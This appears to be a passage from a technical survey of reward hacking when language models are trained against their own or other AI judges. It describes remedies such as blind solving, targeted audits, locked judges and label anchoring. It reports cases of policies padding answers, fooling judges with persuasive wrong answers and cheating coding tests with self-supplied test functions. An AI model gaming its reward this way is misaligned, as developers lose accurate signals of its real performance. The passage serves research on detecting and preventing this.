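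By the end of training, this reward was 0.94, while the true score on 96 held-out cases had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three determined the answer. Two control runs rewarded with the true score averaged 0.87. The model therefore finished 0.20 below the control, more than three times its 0.06 fall from the starting point, and the training reward showed neither loss. In ten repeat runs with other software and model settings, the model always scored below the control, but by much less, between 0.02 and 0.10.

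Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward before training, on texts that contained known errors. The reward that ignored padding scored the worse of two texts higher 21% of the time. In a similar test, a reward that used a language model to read the explanations made this mistake 9% of the time, and the policy trained on it performed the same as the control. This result came from a single run, but it suggests that testing a judge on a small set of deliberately flawed answers can show with little effort whether it is bad.

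Another control is a run in which the model judges answers but gets no reward for its verdicts. With a live judge, the run rewarded from the answer key can serve as this control if the developer records the current policy's P(True) without using it. If the model writes its own grade during training, it must also write one in the control run, as in Africa and Ting's *Honest* condition, because asking for a grade changes the text that training acts on.

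Three of Zhou's five runs with Gemma showed inflation. If 60% of runs inflate, a single run has a 40% chance of showing none, and a developer needs four runs with different random seeds for at least a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. That 60% is a rough estimate from only five runs, so four may be too few. Adding questions doesn't help, because a confidence interval calculated over questions leaves out the variation between runs.

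### How held-out labels get used up

Labels that a developer uses to pick a checkpoint, a prompt or a learning rate help shape the model, even if the model was not trained on them. The chosen option's score on those labels is then biased upwards. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% and are tested on 800 questions, the standard error of each score is 1.7 points. The best of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the chosen checkpoint would appear about 63% accurate. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the actual bias is usually smaller.

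The problem is harder to correct when each result influences what the developer tries next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that standard corrections for repeated testing assume nobody used the test set to choose the candidates. They had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and used the same 2,000 examples to decide which change to adopt. When they selected changes by highest score, 75 of the about 390 changes adopted over 30 runs brought no improvement on 50,000 unseen examples.

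Their remedy is to report only whether a candidate has passed, never its score, and to demand stronger evidence as testing goes on. With one candidate per round and an overall error limit α, the test in round t, after p earlier candidates have passed, uses the significance level

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

With α = 0.05, the significance level is 0.0125 in the first round and about 0.00007 in the fifth if one candidate has already passed. If the old and new versions get different results on 100 questions, the new one has to do better on at least 62 of them in the first round and 70 in the fifth. This procedure adopted no false improvements in the experiment.

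Even so, the careless method produced an equally good final classifier, with a gain of 7.04 points against 7.02. The reused examples overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite similarly reassuring evidence from image recognition and more than a hundred data-science competitions. One explanation is that people mostly react to clear improvements in a single overall score.

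This protection weakens when every test returns several scores. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, trying to rank first on the reused questions without deserving that rank on fresh ones. They succeeded in 49% of trials when they could see the overall score only if it set a new record, and in 95% when they could see the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Ordinary development is less aggressive, and how often it causes the same problem is an open question.

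For a self-judged run, the developer can divide the labelled questions in two. The developer uses the first part at every checkpoint to fill in the four-way table and decide whether to stop. The developer keeps the second part sealed until the checkpoint, prompt and threshold are final, then scores the model on it once. If the result leads to another run, that run needs a new sealed set. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires a candidate to be frozen before anyone collects the fresh sample that tests it.

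Testing can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear, if the statistical method allows repeated looks at the data. *Keep or Roll Back?* used such a method to compare each new driving policy with its predecessor, one pair of drives at a time, and kept the old policy if the labelled drives ran out before a decision. On policy pairs whose true difference was known, the test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of the 59 worse policies.

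### Spending a limited number of checks

Sometimes a developer could establish the truth about any given answer but lacks the resources to do so for all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to use a limited number of checks during training. Their models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing a weak test, which they could cheat by supplying their own test function. A strong check, the problem's real tests, exposed the cheating. A self-judged run has the same structure if we treat the judge's approval as the weak test and the answer key as the strong one.

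Checking answers at random wastes many checks, because the effect of an undetected cheat depends on the other answers in its group. With 16 answers per problem and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, a cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, but only 0.56 if it is one of 12. Li and colleagues therefore checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing answers, until they had checked a third of all passing answers.

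The penalty was just as important. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat and the developer gives each cheat the same reward as an ordinary failure, all 16 rewards are equal and the update is zero. Li and colleagues instead gave a pass 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In a group like this, the penalty exactly reverses the update that the cheats would have produced if they had been rewarded as passes.

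Training started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its answers. With this method, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers instead checked random groups and applied the same penalty, cheating ended at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without checks, and the random checks used about twice as many labels. The method failed when they could check only a tenth of the passing answers. They tested it on two programming and arithmetic tasks with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, for 40 steps, and assumed that the strong check made no mistakes.

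Using these targeted checks to measure cheating would overestimate how common it is. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the answers checked by this method were cheats, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers chose groups at random. A label that has changed a reward is also no longer held out, so measuring the overall rate still requires a random sample that training never uses.

### Using a panel of stronger judges

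For medical advice or scientific explanations, there may be no answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models as a substitute. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers, but their scores were not used in training.

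Every 25 steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The same calculation works with an answer key. The share of wrong answers among those the judge has started to accept since the last checkpoint shows what training is teaching now, because it excludes mistakes that the judge accepted from the beginning.

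A panel is a weaker reference than ground truth because its members can share a mistake. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer 2.7% of the time. If their errors are identical, the figure is 30%. Zhou found that three judges, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, all accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as independence would predict. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts, the panel members scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement (macro-F1), and GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same. The panel's favorable assessment of GPT-OSS-120B may therefore partly reflect shared errors.

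The panel's verdict also depended on whether it used the rubric. The researchers had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the better judge against the original model. The panel's three models chose the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were longer and less accurate.

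A judge also cannot reliably detect its own errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether a strong model could separate correct programs from incorrect ones it had wrongly accepted, and the model's AUC was 0.64. Its AUC was 0.79 on another model's incorrect programs, but the two tests used different programs, so the scores are not directly comparable.

#### A warning sign that needs no labels

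Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that uses neither labels nor a panel. The current policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers without the rubric, and subtract the average it gives them with the rubric. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the difference is −0.5. A value closer to zero means that the policy's writing without the rubric is more like its writing with the rubric.

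With the weak judge, this value peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward continued to rise. In all four main runs, the peak came within 100 steps of the point where the panel scored the policy highest, so it is a useful cue to stop and inspect the answers. But each configuration had only one run, and the researchers checked the signal mainly against the panel. The signal also requires a rubric, so it doesn't apply to a plain P(True) reward, where the judge only assesses whether the answer is correct.

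### What labelled questions can't show

An average over labelled questions can hide the loss of a whole subject. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, the training set of 750 questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. It still had most of the knowledge, since it answered 94% correctly when the researchers blocked that reply.

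This loss did not show up in its accuracy or its overall refusal rate. Overall, students trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that refused equally often. The developer has to break the results down by type of question to see the loss. Separate scores also make it easier to overfit a reused test, so the sealed set is the best place for this breakdown.

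A breakdown can reveal a problem only in the categories it includes. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, driving policies improved on the scenes used in their training loop but did worse in a city absent from their training. Even a judge that made no mistakes on the familiar scenes would have kept 8 of 15 such policies. Held-out questions from the same source as the training data have the same weakness.

Damage is even harder to detect on questions that nobody can label. Labelled questions tend to have short answers that a program or an expert can check, and the judge may be able to solve many of them itself. On a long essay or an unsolved research problem, it may have to rely more on how the answer reads, and that is when it is easiest to fool. If 40% of a policy's mistakes are on questions nobody can label, and the judge accepts 5% of the mistakes on the rest, the judge's overall false-positive rate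 could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. More labels of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

A developer can partly test for this damage by treating a labelled subject as if it had no labels. The developer chooses every setting using other subjects, trains the policy on questions from the held-out subject with only the judge's reward, and checks the hidden labels at the end. If the judge accepts far more mistakes there than on the subjects used for tuning, its accuracy on labelled questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on unlabelled ones. If it doesn't, the developer can have some confidence in the judge on similar subjects, but questions that experts can't answer may differ from those in any labelled subject.

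## Keeping the judge accurate during training

The easiest way to keep the judge from being fooled is to change only how it reaches its verdict, which requires no labels during training. Other methods give the judge true labels to learn from, or replace some of its scores with scores from other sources.

### Making the judge answer first

An ordinary judge reads the policy's answer and decides whether it looks right. In an *independent-answer check*, the judge gives its own answer, and a program accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. Zhou tested two versions. In the first, the judge can see the policy's answer but must write down its own before comparing them. In the second, *blind solving*, the judge never sees the policy's answer.

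Zhou tested a judge on the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write during self-judged training on GSM8K. When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of them. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, or about one of roughly 90. Blind solving, tested on the full test set, also accepted about 1% of wrong answers and kept 97% of the correct ones. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved almost as much when it had to commit first, with its discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

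The judge's own error rate limits how often such a check can fail. Let S be the judge's answer, y the policy's answer and y* the correct one. The program accepts a wrong answer only if S = y while y ≠ y*, and in that case S is wrong too. Every wrong answer that gets through therefore requires a mistake by the judge:

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le P(S \ne y^*)$$

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so at most 7% of all answers can be both wrong and accepted. The judge-truth gap equals that share minus the share of correct answers rejected, so it can't exceed 7 points either. The observed share of wrong answers accepted was much lower because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy.

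Zhou states the limit for the false-positive rate, which can't exceed the judge's error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong. This limit can rise during training. If the policy learned to copy all the judge's answers, its only mistakes would be the judge's, and the judge would accept all of them. The false-positive rate would be 100%, but the policy would be 93% accurate and the gap would still be 7 points.

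The limit is useful only if the candidate answer doesn't influence S, because a judge that copies the candidate is wrong as often as the policy is. Blind solving rules out copying, but committing first does not. Zhou tested committing first only on answers from a policy that had trained against an ordinary judge. A policy trained directly against a judge that commits first might find text that gets the judge to copy.

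#### Blind solving as a reward

When Zhou repeated the training with blind solving as the reward, the judge accepted none of the policy's wrong answers at either checkpoint in any of the three runs. With the ordinary judge, the share of wrong answers accepted had risen from 65% to 89%. Blind solving prevented this increase, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Zhou also used Qwen3-4B as the blind solver for a Gemma-3-12B policy, and again none of three runs showed inflation. Only two of the three random seeds had shown inflation under the ordinary judge, so this amounts to two prevented failures. The ordinary judge in this experiment could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could use up to 2,048, so some of the benefit may come from the extra room to reason.

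The judge probably needs that extra room when it is the same model as the policy. If a live judge answers with the same prompt and settings as the policy, its answer is another sample from the policy. The expected reward for an answer is then the policy's probability of giving it. Hwang and Hwang proved that in this case training can lock in the answer the policy initially favored, even if it is wrong. Zhou's judge had knowledge that the policy's answers didn't reflect, because the policy had to answer without reasoning.

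Solving the problems takes the most compute. A blind solution doesn't depend on the candidate answer, so one solution can be used for every answer to the same question, and a frozen judge can write all the solutions before training starts. Committing first requires a new solution for each answer.

The check also needs a judge that can do the task and answers that a program can match, which excludes most essays. For the programming problems, Zhou used a looser version in which the judge sketched its own algorithm before assessing a program. The table shows the gap when the judge chose among 16 programs.

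| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

The small judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results (0.664 and 0.231). Even the larger judge kept a sizeable gap. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge still had to compare them itself, whereas on GSM8K a program can compare two numbers. The limit derived above therefore doesn't apply here.

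### Why prompts and panels failed

The instruction to recompute failed because nothing forced the judge to follow it. A judge that solved each problem first could have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers, but this one accepted 71.9%, so the candidate answers were influencing its verdicts. A developer can run the same test on any judge that is supposed to solve problems for itself, by measuring how often it gets labelled questions wrong without seeing a candidate answer and comparing that with how often it accepts wrong answers to the same questions.

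Panels of judges look more promising, because a policy would have to fool several models at once. But if one feature of an answer, such as a tidy layout, makes every judge more lenient, their mistakes coincide. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of untidy wrong answers and 90% of tidy ones, and half the wrong answers are tidy. Each judge accepts 55% overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 17% of the time. The actual figure is

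$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) = 0.37$$

If training makes every mistake tidy, the figure rises to 0.73. Zhou proves that under this kind of shared influence, no voting rule helps if an extra "yes" can never count against an answer. Under such a rule, if every judge becomes nearly certain to accept an answer, the panel does too.

Zhou's experiment had a result much like the example's. After a policy was trained for unanimous approval from a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge, all three accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, and its accuracy hadn't changed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that took no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% compared with 56% before. Using a judge from another model family reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Training against the Llama judge alone left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself.

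Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probability of "Yes" over their panel of four judges, which gives a dissenting judge a lot of weight. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.05, the combined probability is 0.46, whereas averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.73. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run.

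### Showing the judge a few true answers

A small number of labels prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long self-judged run on GSM8K, but put the correct number into the judge's prompt for some of the problems, so the judge only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy stayed stable when they showed the answer for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when they showed it for 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems.

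They suggest that the labelled prompts anchor the judge's notion of correctness. But the training never rewarded the judge for accurate verdicts, so any improvement in the judge would be a side effect. A more direct explanation is that persuasive wording stops working on the labelled prompts, so the policy loses a lot of reward there.

The size of that loss depends on the reward formula. Late in training, the judge might score a persuasive wrong answer 0.99 and a plain correct one 0.97 on an unlabelled problem. With a logarithmic reward, the wrong answer earns only 0.02 more. On a labelled problem, the judge might score the wrong answer 0.001 and the correct one 0.99, so the wrong answer earns 6.9 less. Even if only 1% of problems are labelled, they lower the average reward for persuasive wrong answers by 0.069 relative to plain correct answers, while the unlabelled problems raise it by 0.020.

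This calculation depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Rentschler and Roberts did. With the division, both kinds of group would produce advantages of about the same size, so 1% of the prompts would have only about 1% of the influence. Nobody appears to have tested this, so a developer who uses standard GRPO should be cautious about relying on so few labels. The result also comes from one model and one dataset, with answers that are easy to compare.

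Adding a judge's reward to a complete set of labels can reduce accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on eight reading-comprehension datasets, rewarding it both for matching the answer key and for giving answers that the judge found to be supported by the passage. Average accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 62.1% when the answer key was the only reward, and on one dataset it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. But the model did better on a separate test of whether it follows a passage that contradicts common knowledge, scoring 70.4% against 61.8%.

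### Training the judge on labelled answers

The judge can also be trained directly on labels. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* rewards a model for correctly judging its own mathematics answers, which a program checks against a key. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without that balance, a model whose answers are 95% correct could earn 95% of the possible reward by approving every answer.

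The table compares this with ordinary training on the answer key, in which the model learns only to solve problems. It shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

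Learning to solve problems clearly improved judging only in the largest model, and made it worse in the 3-billion-parameter one. Learning to judge improved judging in all three models, and they also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The best schedule alternated several steps of solving with a phase of judging the answers just produced. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 40.3% with alternation, 38.9% with solving alone and 37.2% when every step mixed the two.

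None of these runs used the model's verdicts to reward its answers, so they don't show whether a model rewarded that way would learn to fool the better judge. The method also discards problems the model got wrong on every attempt. The model will be confidently mistaken on some of these, and those are the ones a self-judge most needs to practice on.

#### A score from the last token

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, keep fitting the judge to labels while the policy learns, at almost no extra cost. They pick a token that the model never normally uses, and look at the log-probability the model gives it immediately after finishing an answer. Before training, this is about −23 for the Qwen models, whatever the answer. The self-score is

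$$r_s = 0.1 \times \big(\log \pi_\theta(\text{token}\,|\,x,y) + 23\big)$$

A token log-probability of −23 gives a score, r_s, of 0, and −13 gives a score of 1. Training adds a loss equal to the squared difference between r_s and the mark from the answer key. Even at a score of 1, the token's probability is about two in a million, so learning to judge barely changes how the model writes.

Yang and colleagues scored the models' judgments with an F1 that combines accuracy on right answers with accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that marks every answer correct gets zero. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.2 after ordinary GRPO and 79.6 with the extra loss. For a second 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 38.8 and 77.6. Its expected calibration error on olympiad problems was 0.066.

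The self-score also supplied part of the reward, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the answer key. Including it raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points across three models, compared with leaving it out. The experiment shows that labels can keep a self-judge accurate on the policy's current answers, but because the self-score had so little weight, it hardly tests what happens when the policy trains on that judge alone. Shorter answers also tended to score higher, which may be a weakness. In one group of answers to the same problem, the rank correlation between length and score was −0.83.

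#### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A label marks an answer as wrong but doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get more detailed feedback by giving one copy of the model the reference solution. That copy compares the attempt with the solution and writes a verdict and a critique. A second copy sees only the attempt. It writes its own critiques and learns to match the token probabilities that the first copy assigns to them. It also gets a reward when its verdict matches the true label.

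The trained judge guided Qwen3-8B through up to 20 rounds of revision on hard mathematics problems. With an untrained judge, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. When the two judges accepted the same share of answers, the trained judge accepted three to five times as many correct ones. On problems that the model originally solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one.

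Wu and Raghunathan then froze the judge and trained the policy to revise its work using the critiques. The reward came only from the answer key, so fooling the judge could not increase it. Accuracy on first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same class of problems, although ordinary training on the answer key had stopped helping. For a developer who has answer keys, this is a safer way to use a self-judge than using its verdict as the reward.

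#### Tying a model's self-assessment to checked results

Two large training projects built the connection to checked results into the reward system. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a judge on mathematical proofs that human experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A second judge, the *meta-verifier*, checked whether the flaws listed in a critique were really there. The policy then wrote each proof together with an assessment of it, and earned

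$$0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{accuracy of the self-assessment})$$

Suppose the trained judge gives a proof 0. A policy that claims a score of 1 for it earns nothing, while one that reports the flaw and describes it correctly earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Inflating the grade therefore never raises the reward, unlike in Africa and Ting's experiment. The policy can still gain by writing a proof that fools the trained judge.

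Wu and Raghunathan tried a meta-verifier, using GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques, and found it had little effect. The test was only approximate because they didn't have the original meta-verifier.

Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes using the model to judge its own answers to requests that have no answer key, such as creative writing. The model compares pairs of answers against a rubric, and its preferences become the reward. During training, the developers keep updating the judge with answers to other prompts, where a program can check correctness. The method assumes that judging skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to writing, which is plausible for errors of fact or logic but less so for style.

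### Stopping a self-judge from approving everything

Dash and colleagues designed Soft-SVeRL to prevent the always-yes collapse that they had seen in unprotected training. The training objective has three parts:

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}$$

J_gen rewards answers that pass the checklist, J_ver rewards verdicts that match known labels, and J_part penalizes "Yes" verdicts on answers that failed. The constants λ_v and λ_p weight J_ver and J_part.

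1. The model writes several answers to a prompt and judges every checklist item several times for each answer.
2. An item passes if at least 75% of its verdicts are "Yes". An answer that passes every item earns 1, and any other answer earns partial credit.
3. Items with at least 75% "Yes" verdicts go into a store of examples labelled as passes, and those with at most 37.5% go in as failures. The program discards the rest.
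4. The model practises judging on examples from this store and from a fixed set with true labels, and earns a reward for each verdict that matches.
5. For answers that failed at least one item, the update makes the "Yes" verdicts less likely.

If an answer meets nine requirements out of ten, the penalty in the last step lowers the probability of "Yes" on those nine as well, provided they received any "Yes" verdicts. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 73.9% before training and changed as follows with each version.

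| Version | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| True labels, three verdicts per item, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Smaller penalty, λ_p = 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Adding the model's own labelled answers | 76.3% |
| Eight verdicts per item instead of three | 77.0% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The individual steps in the table could easily be due to chance, and even the full gain of 3.1 points is modest evidence.

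A stronger outside judge, GPT-OSS-120B, brought the same policy to 85.0%, but that run lasted 500 steps. The policy had already reached 84.0% at 200 steps, the closest available comparison, so training length probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The short runs also leave the main question open, because nobody has shown that the protections hold for 400 steps, the length of the unprotected run that collapsed.

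The checklist itself may help keep a judge accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge the same answers in two ways. When it gave a single verdict on the whole answer, it accepted 48% of the answers that met every requirement and 34% of those that didn't. When it judged each requirement separately, it accepted 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't. Judging requirements separately takes more verdicts, but it needs no correctness labels if a model writes the checklist.

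### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

Chen and Pan locked the judge in their image generator after its first 250 steps to keep it from drifting. This removed 89% of the damage caused by sharing weights, but the policy still learned to fool the locked judge, so they replaced some of the judge's scores with scores from their outside panel.

The panel scores only one image in 16. To choose which ones, the program also scores each image with the current weights, without using that score as the reward, and subtracts the locked judge's score. A large positive difference suggests that the shared weights now produce more lenient scores for that image. When the differences in a group of 12 images are unusually large, which happens on about a quarter of steps, the panel scores the three images with the largest differences, and its scores replace the judge's. The program also fits a line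 relating the difference to the judge's error and uses it to correct the scores of the remaining images.

The locked judge also scores each image at several levels of added noise, which makes it harder for an image to score well because of a fragile detail. The table shows results for the Scale-RAE generator, averaged over five seeds.

| Source of the reward | Share of images scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
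|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 76.9 | – |
| Locked judge only | none | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.5 |
| Locked judge and panel | 1/16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.6 |
| The same, with several noise levels | 1/16 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 2.9 |
| Full method, choosing which images to check | 1/16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.9 |
| Panel only | all | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.4 |
| Separate model that checks prompt matching | all | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.4 |

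The outside scores made the largest difference, changing a 4.6-point loss on GenEval into a 4.9-point gain. The full method did better than a separate judge that scored every image, and took less than a third of the time per step. It still reached 57.5 with outside scores for one image in 32. The results followed the same order with a second generator, Show-o2.

Scoring every image with the panel gave worse results than scoring one in 16. The panel predicts which images people like, while GenEval tests whether an image matches its prompt, so a policy trained on the panel alone learns the panel's errors. A penalty on divergence from the starting model couldn't replace the outside scores, because weak penalties left the damage in place and strong ones stopped the policy from learning.

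Most of this design could carry over to a language model, but the noise levels, which account for about 4 points of the gain, have no obvious equivalent in text. A developer could compare the live and locked P(True) of each answer and check those with the largest increase from locked to live, using a person or an answer key. An answer that the live judge scores at 0.95 and the locked one at 0.60 should be checked before an answer that both score at 0.95. Some checks should also go to random answers, because a fooling answer that both judges overrate may show no difference.

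### Renewing the judge when progress stalls

A frozen judge becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change, so a long run may need a new one. Chen and Pan retrained their judge on its own labels, but each recovery was weaker than the last. Soft-SVeRL also trains on the model's own verdicts, but alongside true labels, which may be why the self-labeled examples did no visible harm.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, updated a judge with human labels instead. Their system, VeriFine, trains models that drive cars and explain their decisions. The judge is a separate model, so it can't drift with the policy. VeriFine uses human help when the policy's measured performance has stopped improving over recent checks, or when the judge's scores and measured performance have diverged. For example, if the average judge score rises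 by 5 points while performance rises by 1, the discrepancy is 4.

Human experts then score a selection of the current policy's outputs, including cases where the judge was uncertain or inconsistent. An AI agent revises the judge's rubric to match the experts' scores and sends them the remaining disagreements. The experts can correct the rubric or change their own scores. A small, fast model learns to imitate the revised judge and supplies the reward for the next round. The experts' scores on the test cases stayed fixed, so the judge's test results couldn't improve through experts changing those scores to match the judge's.

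The first small judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the cases collected in its own round, but only 0.07 on the harder cases collected in the next. The renewed judge had a correlation of 0.74 on the harder cases. The two collections together contained 612 driving scenes, and another 732 were set aside for testing.

The policy's reasoning score rose from 60.6 before training to 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 in successive rounds. These scores came from a fixed judge that was given human-written reference explanations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. Each round started from the original policy, which prevents a policy from carrying over tricks that worked on an earlier judge. Restarting takes more compute than continuing from the last checkpoint, but it makes the rounds easier to compare.

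### Which remedy fits which failure

The table covers models fooling the judge, the judge drifting, and frozen judges becoming outdated. The amounts in it each come from a single experiment, so they are starting points rather than known requirements.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind solving, or committing to an answer first | Fooling | None in training; some beforehand to confirm that the judge can do the task |
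| Showing the judge some true answers | Late collapse under a live judge | Answers for 1% to 10% of prompts |
| Fitting the judge to marked answers throughout training | Drift and staleness | A mark for every answer used to train the judge |
| Soft-SVeRL's label training and "Yes" penalty | Drift towards approving everything | A fixed set of labelled checklist items |
| Locking the judge | Drift | None |
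| Replacing some of the judge's scores | Fooling and staleness | An outside score for about one answer in 16 |
| Renewing the judge with human scores | Staleness | A few hundred scored cases per round |
| Panels of ordinary judges | Fooling, but failed in both experiments | None |
| Telling the judge to recompute | Fooling, but failed | None |
| Renewing the judge with its own labels | Staleness, but recoveries weakened each time | None |
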